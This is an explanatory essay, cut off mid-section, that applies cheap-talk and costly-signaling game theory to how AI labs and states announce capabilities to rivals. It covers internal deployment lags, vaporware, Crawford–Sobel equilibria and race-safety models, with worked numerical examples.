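# Cheap talk and costly signals in AI capability announcements

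## AI capability announcements and why rivals cannot check them

A capability announcement is a public claim by an AI developer or a government about what its AI systems can do, or will be able to do by some date. Customers, investors and regulators read these claims, and so do competitors, who have to decide how fast to push their own work but often cannot test the claims. Economists have studied the same problem in other markets since the 1970s, such as the used car market, where the seller knows the car's quality and the buyer does not. Two families of models apply: cheap talk models, which deal with statements that cost nothing to make, and costly signaling models, which deal with actions that a weaker party would not find worth copying.

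### What an outsider can check

Rivals can check a capability claim most easily when the model has been released. The Chinese lab Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *The Wire* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's daily digest of AI news. Moonshot also promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, by 4 November. A rival that has the weights can run any test it likes on its own machines.

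A published result gives a rival limited evidence of what an AI system can do. Anyone can check a mathematical proof without access to the system that found it, but the proof alone does not show how many attempts failed or how much a human guided the system.

When a lab reports a score on a private test, outsiders see the number and have to trust the lab for the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Everyone else had the evaluation results that Anthropic chose to publish. Buck points out in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, that even these results gave outside researchers some idea of what the model could do.

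Nobody can check a dated forecast until the date arrives. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away. People outside the labs make similar forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of such a forecast rests on private knowledge. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, with a published study of one lab as its main evidence.

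Rivals also cannot check a lab's remarks about models it has built but not released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates contributed to the story. Competitors who read it learn that a gap exists, but they get no model to run or score to compare.

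### The lag between internal and public models

Labs use their newest models in-house for "weeks or months" before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). During that time, claims about the model may go untested. More precise figures are scarce and measure different things.

| Model | What the figure measures | Length | Source |
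|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining, the first large stage of training, to release | about 7 months | Buck |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Internal use before public launch | about 6 months | Delaney and colleagues |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Earliest known existence to release, November 2023 to September 2024 | 10 months | Buck |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | One outside tester's access before launch | 3 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |
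| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal availability to announcement, 24 February to 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | Delaney and colleagues |

The three-week lag for GPT-5 is a minimum, since OpenAI may have tested the model internally for longer. The six-week lag for Mythos Preview is measured to its announcement, and Anthropic had no plan to put that model on general sale. Still, the lag seems to have shrunk after GPT-4, which Buck attributes to competition between the labs. Overall, Buck tentatively guesses that working inside a leading lab is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. This guess concerns information useful for AI safety, and Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip. Labs hear gossip too, and some track rumors about their competitors well, so rivals are seldom completely ignorant.

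Buck wrote before the Axios story, and there are reasons to expect the lag to grow again. Mills describes a debate inside both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because the companies have struggled to make them safe enough to release. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to become reluctant, for commercial reasons, to release a model that speeds up AI research, since it would speed up their competitors' research too. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant thought that a lab would keep its large model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it, so even the product on sale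 would reveal little about the lab's best model. Buck adds that a lab confident of its lead feels less pressure to release anything. If that is right, the lag will be longest when one lab is far ahead and its rivals most want to know what it has.

A lab could let an outsider check its claims, and Anthropic did so up to a point. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. The details that would let a rival check the claim would also help the rival catch up. METR's *Independent Assessment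 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up other developers.

The lag matters for more than curiosity. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, built it into a model of two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere between the two. If both firms hold their deployed models to that pace, they run no risk of a shared disaster. But each firm sees the other's capability only after a lag *L*, when the other deploys. (Fudenberg and Koh cite METR for the existence of this gap and put no number of months on it.) A firm that secretly races gains 1 − *g* on its rival in every unit of time, so by the time the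 rival notices, the lead is

(1 − *g*) × *L*.

With *g* at one half and a lag of six months, that comes to three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain restraint at any lag, and when it is high enough they can sustain it at every lag. At risks in between, they can sustain it only if *L* is below a cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. The firms in their model make no announcements, and each learns about the other's progress only from what the other deploys. An announcement would be an attempt to tell the rival about progress before deployment reveals it.

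### Alpha, Beta and the terms of the game

Suppose two labs, Alpha and Beta, are competing. Alpha knows its own progress, a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means its internal model is no better than the one it sells and 1 means the largest advance Beta thinks possible. Beta knows only that all values are equally likely. Alpha says or does something, and Beta then chooses how hard to race, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

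In the terms used in *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994), Alpha is the sender and Beta is the receiver. Alpha's progress is its type, which is what Alpha knows about itself and Beta does not. Beta's initial view of Alpha's type is its prior belief. Each side has a payoff, a number that measures how well things turn out for it, which may depend on Alpha's type, Alpha's message and Beta's action.

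Beta's best effort equals Alpha's progress. If it puts in less, it falls behind, and if it puts in more, it wastes money and cuts corners on safety. Its loss is the square of the difference between its effort and Alpha's progress, so it does best by setting its effort to the average of the values it thinks Alpha's progress could take, weighted by how likely each is. With no news, it picks 0.5, and its loss averages 1/12. This rule assumes that Beta should put in more effort when Alpha is stronger. Real laggards sometimes give up instead, and economists who study research races have modeled that too.

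Now let Alpha have the option of announcing a breakthrough. Beta thinks that Alpha would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if its progress is above 0.5, and with probability 0.3 if it is below. Before hearing anything, Beta gives each half of the scale a probability of 0.5. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that Alpha is in the upper half once it has made the claim:

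(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

Progress averages 0.75 in the upper half and 0.25 in the lower, so Beta's best estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, and it races harder in response. If Alpha says nothing, the chance that it is in the upper half falls to 0.125 and Beta's estimate falls to about 0.31. If Beta thought a weak Alpha would make the claim as often as a strong one, the announcement would not change Beta's estimate, however impressive the wording.

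The 0.3 in this calculation is unreliable because Alpha chooses what to announce and knows how Beta will react. If the claim is free and a weak Alpha likes the reaction, it will make the claim more than 30% of the time, and Beta will expect this and discount what it hears. In an equilibrium, neither lab can gain by changing its strategy given the other's, and Beta's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what Alpha actually does. In a separating equilibrium, different types of Alpha send different messages, so Beta learns the type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so Beta learns nothing from it. Other equilibria mix the two, with some types sending distinct messages and others sharing one.

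Alpha knows its progress exactly, which is a simplification, because a real lab may not. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible readings and that researchers on both sides were quite uncertain about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

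### Three kinds of message

Whether a weak Alpha can get away with the claim depends on what sort of message it is. In Kreps and Sobel's example, a used-car seller knows whether the car is good or a lemon. Telling the buyer that it is good is cheap talk, because the words cost nothing and bind nobody, and the buyer cannot check them. A seller who offers to pay for all repairs over the next four months sends a costly signal, because the owner of a lemon would expect bigger repair bills from the same promise. Kreps and Sobel rule out direct evidence by assumption, but a real seller might let the buyer's own mechanic inspect the car. That would be verifiable evidence, which the buyer can check and the owner of a lemon could not produce.

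Alpha uses cheap talk when it says its internal model is far ahead, and provides verifiable evidence when it gives Beta a model it can run. A costly signal is harder to find because expense alone is not enough. The price or payoff must also differ between strong and weak labs. If a press event would cost either kind of lab ten million dollars and impress Beta equally, both will pay for it or neither will.

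One announcement often mixes claims that outsiders can check with claims they cannot. Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro combined a model that outsiders could test with a promise about the weights that they could not verify until the deadline. Access also varies by audience. Anthropic's cybersecurity partners could try Mythos Preview, while a rival lab had to take the published scores largely on trust. For the METR assessment, Anthropic showed evidence to METR, but its rivals received METR's conclusions with much of the supporting evidence removed. They had to trust METR's judgment of material they could not see, rather than Anthropic's word alone. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where evidence is missing.

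The classification can also change over time. If Alpha boasts about an internal model and releases it six weeks later, Beta can then compare the boast with the product. If Alpha never releases the model, Beta may never be able to check. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for this case, in which a company uses a model only in-house for its entire lifetime.

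## What labs and states want rivals to believe

If every type of Alpha wants Beta to think it as advanced as possible, Alpha's cheap talk can't change Beta's estimate. Smith proves this for a firm talking to investors in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*, and the proof also applies to the two labs. Suppose Alpha sometimes says "breakthrough" and sometimes says "steady progress", and Beta's estimate is 0.7 after "breakthrough" and 0.4 after "steady progress". Every type would then say "breakthrough", because both messages are cheap talk and every type prefers the higher estimate. This contradicts the assumption that Alpha sometimes says "steady progress". So all the messages Alpha uses must leave Beta with the same estimate. Because Beta's estimates after the various messages must average to its initial estimate of 0.5, that shared estimate is also 0.5.

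Economists call this outcome a babbling equilibrium. Babbling is possible in every cheap talk game, even when the two sides want the same thing. If Beta ignores all messages, Alpha gains nothing by choosing them carefully, and if Alpha's messages are random, Beta is right to ignore them. The proof shows that when Alpha has a one-sided aim, it can do no better than babbling. The same reasoning applies if every type wants to look weak, because every type would then send whichever message lowered Beta's estimate most.

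Alpha can still reveal information that doesn't change Beta's estimate. In Smith's example, Alpha says "tea" if its type is near either end of the scale and "coffee" if its type is in the middle. Beta learns whether Alpha is unusual, but its best estimate is 0.5 either way, so it puts in the same effort. Alpha could convey some useful information if it wanted Beta to overrate it only by a limited amount.

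Critics often accuse computer companies of vaporware, which means announcing a nonexistent new version of a product to scare off competitors. Haan (2003), in *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence*, modeled an established firm that knows whether it has a new version and a possible competitor that does not know. The competitor makes money by entering only if the established firm has no new version. The established firm signals through how much of its current product it sells, so this is not pure cheap talk, but the outcome is much the same. Haan proves that no equilibrium separates the two kinds of firm. In the most plausible equilibrium, a firm with no new version sells exactly as much as a firm with one would, so every firm in effect claims to have innovated.

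The bluff can work even though the competitor learns nothing from it. In numbers scaled up from the model, suppose that entry costs 20 and brings in 28 against a firm that is bluffing and 0 against one that is not. A competitor that knew the truth would enter against every bluffer. If it thinks the odds are even, it expects entry to bring in only 14, so it stays out. A weak firm therefore gains from bluffing as long as the competitor puts the chance of a bluff below about 70%. Above that, the competitor enters. Haan also finds that the option of bluffing can make a firm willing to pay for research it would otherwise skip, since even a failed project may keep the competitor out.

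### Reasons to look strong, weak or level

Not every lab or state wants to look as strong as possible, but one that wants to deter a rival will exaggerate its strength in the hope that the rival gives up. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think itself far behind, stay out of an arms race and give way on foreign policy. The US Air Force did come to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if Soviet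 leaders had backed up their claims, but they had few missiles to show.

Whether news of a breakthrough discourages a rival depends on the rival's own progress. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. A firm can prove that it has made the first one without revealing how. A rival still looking for its first breakthrough then cuts its effort, but one that has already made it works harder because it now knows that the race is level. Firms in the model reveal a breakthrough at once only if research is slow, since the rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never reveal it, and if the difficulty is in between, each firm would prefer the other to reveal first.

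Experimental evidence is less encouraging for a lab that hopes to deter rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who fell behind in a simulated race turned to unsafe development. They did so less when the risk to themselves was high, but some continued even then. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict who would.

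A sender that expects its rival to respond by racing harder, as Beta does, would rather understate its progress, because a rival that believes the understatement relaxes. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite program before 1957, and President Eisenhower put a low priority on launching an American satellite quickly. He changed course after the Soviets launched Sputnik that October, and the United States put its own satellite in orbit four months later.

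Kocourek notes that a firm can show that it has made a breakthrough but cannot show that it has not. Likewise, a lab that demonstrates a strong model cannot show that it has no stronger one, so modest claims about capabilities are hard to prove. Some companies also avoid producing information that might leak. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Strategic Information Asceticism*, cite Apple, which tightly limited outside market testing of the first iPhone, and OpenAI, which released ChatGPT suddenly instead of testing it more extensively. Both gave up useful test results to avoid alerting competitors.

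States have another reason to look weak if a rival might attack or punish them. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the secrecy prevented a regional arms race and kept the international response moderate. AI programs could face a similar threat. Fudenberg and Koh cite two recent proposals in which the United States and China would keep each other cooperative by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centers. A government that took such a threat seriously would want to seem well short of whatever might trigger an attack.

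A lab that wants to avoid regulation at home may prefer to talk about its rivals. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. That argument is more persuasive if the competitors look close behind, so a leading lab has a reason to play down its lead. Competitors hear the argument too, and any that are convinced by it have a reason to keep racing.

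A lab may also want to persuade its rivals to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both said they would favor a pause if every competitor paused. In September Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Rivals who hear such statements need to know whether the speaker would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. With more trust, stopping at once is also an equilibrium. But a firm that never intends to stop also gains when its rival does, so it will make the same promise, and the benchmark proof applies to promises as well as boasts.

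A lab that wants a slowdown has reason to claim that the race is level. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two firms slow down together only after the one behind has raced to catch up. If the rival believed that they were already level, the leader could get the slowdown and keep its lead. In the basic version of the model, the firms can see each other's capability, so the leader can't mislead its rival this way.

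### Why close races are dangerous

A rival's beliefs also affect how much safety it gives up. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each state has a capability *x*, which comes by chance from a range that both know. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *x* − *s*. If the two performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

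e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

The decisiveness of the race, *m*, is how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 65% chance when *m* is 6. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *η* if the other side wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *η* measures the enmity between the two.

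The model has three information settings. Each state knows both states' capabilities in the public setting, only its own in the private setting, and neither in the third.

The danger of a close race is easiest to see in the public setting when the race is fully decisive, so that the better performer always wins. Call the gap in capability *Δ*. The state that is behind could accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *η*) times the leader's safety level. It will therefore cut its own safety as far as that value in order to win, but no further. The leader can be safer than its rival by at most *Δ* and still stay in front. Putting these together, the leader's safety level is *Δ* + (1 − *η*) times itself, which gives

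*s* = *Δ*/*η*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at 0.9 and a gap of 0.09, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A gap of 0.45 lowers that chance to 50%, and with a gap of 0.9 or more the leader can be completely safe. States cut corners when they learn they are close, but have little reason to when they learn they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues see the second pattern in countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but publicly trail the nuclear powers by a wide margin and have not tried to catch up.

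When capabilities are private, so that each state knows only its own, the danger comes from weak states. A strong state knows it is probably ahead and invests in safety, while a weak one assumes it is behind and gambles. When both are weak, a reckless state wins. Making capabilities public removes some of this gambling but shows close rivals that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that don't know any state's capability, even their own, are never in more danger than states that know only their own.

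In the model, states take more risks when a race is more decisive, meaning that small leads count for more. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that states are likely to see a race as decisive when they expect rapid progress, and warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add to the danger. A forecast that powerful AI is two years away could make a race more dangerous even if rivals learned nothing from it about who was ahead.

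The model also gives the two sides different reasons to mislead. In the fully decisive case, each side does better when the gap is wider, because its rival then behaves more safely. A leader would therefore like to seem further ahead than it is, and a state that is behind would like to seem further behind. But nobody in the model can announce, hide or fake anything, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

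### When honesty pays

An announcement can also affect how much a rival thinks the technology is worth. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) considers an established firm and a possible entrant, each with a private forecast of whether a new product will sell. The established firm develops the product only if its forecast is good. If the entrant believes an announcement, it is discouraged by the prospect of a competitor but encouraged because it infers that the established firm's forecast is good.

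The balance depends on how good the established firm is at forecasting. If its forecasts are poor, the entrant learns little about the market from an announcement and worries mainly about competition, so the firm announces a product whether or not it plans to make one. This is vaporware again. If its forecasts are good, an announcement would attract the entrant, so the firm says nothing even while it develops the product. Ofek and Turut call this suddenware. Both results hold when the firm gains little from telling customers about the product in advance.

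Honest announcements, or trueware, appear when the forecasts are good and customers respond strongly. *Technical Appendix for Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (2012) shows why customers are needed. Suppose only the entrant is listening and the established firm always tells the truth. If the entrant spends less on research after an announcement than after silence, an established firm with no plans will announce too. If the entrant spends more, an established firm with real plans will keep quiet. Honesty breaks down in both cases, for the same reason as in the benchmark proof.

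If customers will put off buying when they expect a new product, a firm with real plans may gain from announcing them, because later sales to those customers can be worth the extra competition. A firm with no plans has nothing to sell them, and a false announcement would only make the entrant spend more, so the firm stays silent even though nobody would punish it for lying.

AI labs may face a similar choice. When a lab announces that a new training method works, its rivals learn that the method is worth trying. That would give the lab a reason not to boast about methods it has, unless customers or investors rewarded it for boasting.

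### What silence means

Rivals cannot assume that a quiet lab has nothing to report. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each has a slow method and can spend time looking for a faster one. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow method takes six years on average, finding the fast one takes three, and finishing with the fast one takes another year. A firm that knows nothing of its rival's progress should look for the fast method, since that route takes four years on average instead of six.

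Suppose Alpha has found the fast method. If Beta knows this, it should stop searching and use the slow method, because Alpha will probably finish soon. If success arrives at random at a steady rate, Beta has a 1 in 7 chance of finishing first. If Beta does not know, it keeps searching and its chance falls to 1 in 8. Alpha gains by saying nothing, because Beta wastes time looking for a method that Alpha already has.

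The two firms would do best jointly if Alpha patented the fast method and licensed it to Beta. Kim and Poggi find that firms may instead keep the method secret when the prize is large compared with the cost of research and the law strongly protects a firm that discovered a method independently before its rival patented it. That protection lets the firm keep using the method, so secrecy is less risky. With a smaller prize or weaker protection, firms patent and share. If the effect of the prize's size carries over to AI, labs have more reason to hide their breakthroughs as the race becomes more valuable.

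If Alpha has not found the fast method, it would like Beta to think it has. If Beta believes this and settles for the slow method, Alpha's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 57%. If Alpha has found the fast method, it wants to look weak instead. Only an Alpha without the method would therefore want to send a message that convinced Beta it had the method, so Beta cannot learn from a claim that Alpha could make whether or not it was true.

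Firms also keep quiet about failure. Kocourek cites a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm that has abandoned a dead end does not disclose it, so its rival keeps wasting money there. In the two-stage race of *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), firms disclose a first-stage success only if it comes soon after the start, and no firm discloses after a certain date, so silence late in such a race is not a sign of failure. Gans (2026), in *Competitive Exposure and Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, finds that entrepreneurs may test their ideas less publicly as they become more confident, because secrecy preserves their head start.

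How Beta should interpret silence depends on which labs it expects to announce breakthroughs. When Beta assumed that a strong Alpha would announce a breakthrough with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, silence cut its estimate from 0.5 to about 0.31. Suppose Beta instead expects a strong Alpha to announce with probability 0.3, because it has something to hide, and a weak one with probability 0.6. The chance that a silent Alpha is in the upper half is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.64, and Beta's estimate rises to 0.57.

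## How vague claims can still carry information

In the benchmark case, Alpha's words were useless because every type of Alpha wanted the highest possible estimate. Words work better if Alpha wants Beta to overreact only slightly. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that Alpha will then in effect report only which of a few ranges its progress falls in, and that Beta can do better when the two sides want more similar things. Much of the later research on cheap talk builds on the Crawford–Sobel model.

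### Why exact claims fail

Beta's payoff is still −(*a* − *t*)², where *a* is its effort and *t* is Alpha's progress, again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Alpha's payoff is

−(*a* − *t* − *b*)²,

so it wants Beta's effort to be higher than its own progress by *b*. This *b* is Alpha's bias, and both labs know it. With a bias of 0.05 and progress of 0.40, Alpha would like Beta to choose 0.45. It would rather have Beta know the truth and choose 0.40 than panic and choose 0.60.

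Suppose Alpha announces its exact progress and Beta believes it. If its progress were 0.40, Alpha would announce 0.45 and get exactly the response it wants. Beta would expect this and subtract 0.05 from every figure, so Alpha would announce 0.50, and so on. No code would prevent this, because if Beta can work out Alpha's exact progress from what it says, Alpha can always say what a lab 0.05 further along would say.

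A lab has less reason to exaggerate when even the smallest exaggeration available is large. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example in which progress can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the bias is 3/16 and Beta believes what it hears, a lab at 0 will claim to be at 1/4, because that overshoots the lab's ideal response by only 1/16, while the truth falls short by 3/16. If the bias is less than 1/8, the lie overshoots by more than the truth falls short, so every lab tells the truth.

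A continuous scale has no such steps, but Alpha can create them by making only a few broad claims. If Alpha is just short of a "breakthrough", it must then choose between a claim that leaves Beta a little too relaxed and one that alarms Beta far too much.

### Where the boundaries fall

Suppose Alpha divides the scale into ranges and says only which one it is in. Beta's best response is the midpoint of that range. A lab exactly on the boundary *t*ₙ between two ranges must be indifferent between the two claims, because otherwise labs just to one side of it would switch. It is indifferent when its ideal response, *t*ₙ + *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

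(*t*ₙ + *b*) − (*t*ₙ₋₁ + *t*ₙ)/2 = (*t*ₙ + *t*ₙ₊₁)/2 − (*t*ₙ + *b*).

Rearranging gives

*t*ₙ₊₁ − *t*ₙ = (*t*ₙ − *t*ₙ₋₁) + 4*b*,

so each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. It is enough to check the boundaries, since labs above a boundary prefer the higher response and labs below it prefer the lower one.

If the lowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges fill the scale when *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1. The width *w* has to be positive, so *N* ranges are possible only if

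2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so Alpha can use at most three ranges. The lowest is 0.13 wide, and each of the next two is 0.2 wider than the one before.

| Alpha's progress | What Alpha says | Beta's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "early days" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "good progress" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "breakthrough" | 0.73 |

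A lab at 0.40 wants Beta to choose an effort of 0.45. If the lab says "good progress", Beta's effort is 0.15 lower than the lab wants, and if it says "breakthrough", Beta's effort is 0.28 higher. So the lab truthfully says "good progress", although nobody can check its claim or punish it for lying.

Beta's average loss equals the variance that remains after it hears the claim. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, use the formula

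1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss that would remain if the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. With three ranges and a bias of 0.05, the total is 0.016, compared with 0.083 without any communication, so three vague phrases remove about four fifths of Beta's uncertainty.

| Bias | Most ranges possible | Width of lowest range | Width of highest range | Beta's remaining variance |
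|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.25, Alpha wants Beta to overreact by a quarter of the scale. That is enough to make even two ranges impossible, so Alpha's words convey nothing, even if Alpha doesn't want the maximum response.

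Alpha's bias hurts Alpha too. Its average loss is Beta's remaining variance plus *b*², which is 0.018 with three ranges and 0.086 with none. If Alpha could commit in advance to reporting its exact progress, it would lose only 0.0025. Alpha gains nothing on average from the temptation to exaggerate, because Beta allows for it and Beta's average effort is 0.5 in every case.

According to Wolitzky, the pattern also holds for losses that aren't squared, as long as each side's ideal response rises with Alpha's progress, Alpha's ideal is always higher than Beta's by at least some minimum, and some technical conditions are met. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem was right by supplying a correct proof.

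### Precise admissions and coarse boasts

In the example, "early days" narrows Alpha's progress to a range 0.13 wide, while "breakthrough" leaves a range four times as wide. Labs at 0.5 and 0.95 both say "breakthrough" and get the same reaction. Stronger adjectives wouldn't help the better lab, because the weaker one would use them too. An admission of weakness is more precise because few labs with an upward bias would want to understate their progress.

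The middle claim, "good progress", lowers Beta's estimate from 0.50 to 0.30, because a lab with more to report would have said "breakthrough". A rival that worked harder after every positive-sounding announcement would therefore be making a mistake.

All this assumes that Alpha wants Beta to do more. A lab that wants its rival to relax has the opposite bias. *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides (Dean 2017), works through a version in which the sender wants a lower response than the receiver does. In that version, each range is narrower than the one below it. With a bias of 0.05, the boundaries move to 0.53 and 0.87, so a claim of great strength is the most precise and a modest claim covers more than half the scale. Beta therefore needs to know whether Alpha wants it to do more or less before it can interpret either claim.

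### What could limit a lab's bias

Alpha's payoff in the model is equivalent to

2*ba* − (*a* − *t*)²,

apart from terms that Beta's response can't change. The first part is a steady gain from every increase in Beta's response. The second is a loss when Beta misjudges Alpha, in either direction. The first part is easy to find in real labs. The second is harder to justify, and without it the bias has no limit.

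A shared danger could give labs Alpha and Beta some common interest. If Beta greatly overestimates Alpha, it may cut corners on safety, and Alpha would suffer from any resulting disaster too. If Beta greatly underestimates Alpha, it may be unprepared for something that hurts them both. The argument is more convincing for defensive work than for racing. Suppose a lab tells a software company how good its new model is at hacking, and the company decides how much to spend on fixing its code. Both want the spending to match the threat, but the lab would take some of the blame for an attack and bears none of the cost of the repairs, so it has a limited bias toward more spending. Two labs racing for the same customers have much less common interest.

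A fear of going too far doesn't have the same effect on its own. Suppose Alpha wants to look strong without alarming anyone, and would like Beta's response to be 0.8 regardless of Alpha's actual progress. Every type of Alpha would then choose whichever claim brought Beta closest to 0.8, and Beta would learn nothing. For ranges to form, a weak Alpha has to want a weaker response than a strong Alpha does.

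The bias of 0.05 is only an illustration, because outsiders can't observe a lab's preferences, and the bias may also change as competition between labs changes. The model is better for working out the direction of a claim's bias than its size.

### Why nothing guarantees the best outcome

With a bias of 0.05, the game has an equilibrium with three ranges, another with two, and the babbling equilibrium that every cheap talk game has. Both labs do better on average with three ranges, but neither can move to that equilibrium by changing only its own strategy.

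Wolitzky describes an argument from work by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the equilibrium with three ranges. Suppose a lab with no progress could prove it, and Beta would then respond at 0. The lab's ideal response is 0.05. If Beta learns nothing from announcements, it responds at 0.5, and if there are two ranges, it responds to the lower one at 0.2. Both are further from the lab's ideal than 0 is, so the lab would rather confess. With three ranges it gets 0.07, which is closer to its ideal than 0 is, so it has no reason to confess. Only the equilibrium with three ranges passes this test. The test is persuasive if a rival would believe a confession, which seems reasonable when everyone knows the lab wants to look strong. A small cost of lying also helps to select this equilibrium, under some further assumptions about how the two sides use language.

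### How people play the game

The model is hard to test with field data because researchers can't see how far two sides' preferences differ. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) set the difference themselves in a laboratory at UCLA, with mostly undergraduate subjects. They published the study in *Games and Economic Behavior* (Cai and Wang 2006).

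In each round a computer picked a secret number *s* from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender could report any of these numbers or have the computer pick one at random from a set, such as 5, 7 and 9. The receiver saw the resulting number and chose an action *a* from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 − 10|*s* − *a*|^1.4 points, and the sender earned 110 − 10|*s* + *d* − *a*|^1.4, so the sender wanted an action *d* higher than *s*. Both saw the true number after each round. No two subjects met more than once in a session, so reputations could not affect their choices.

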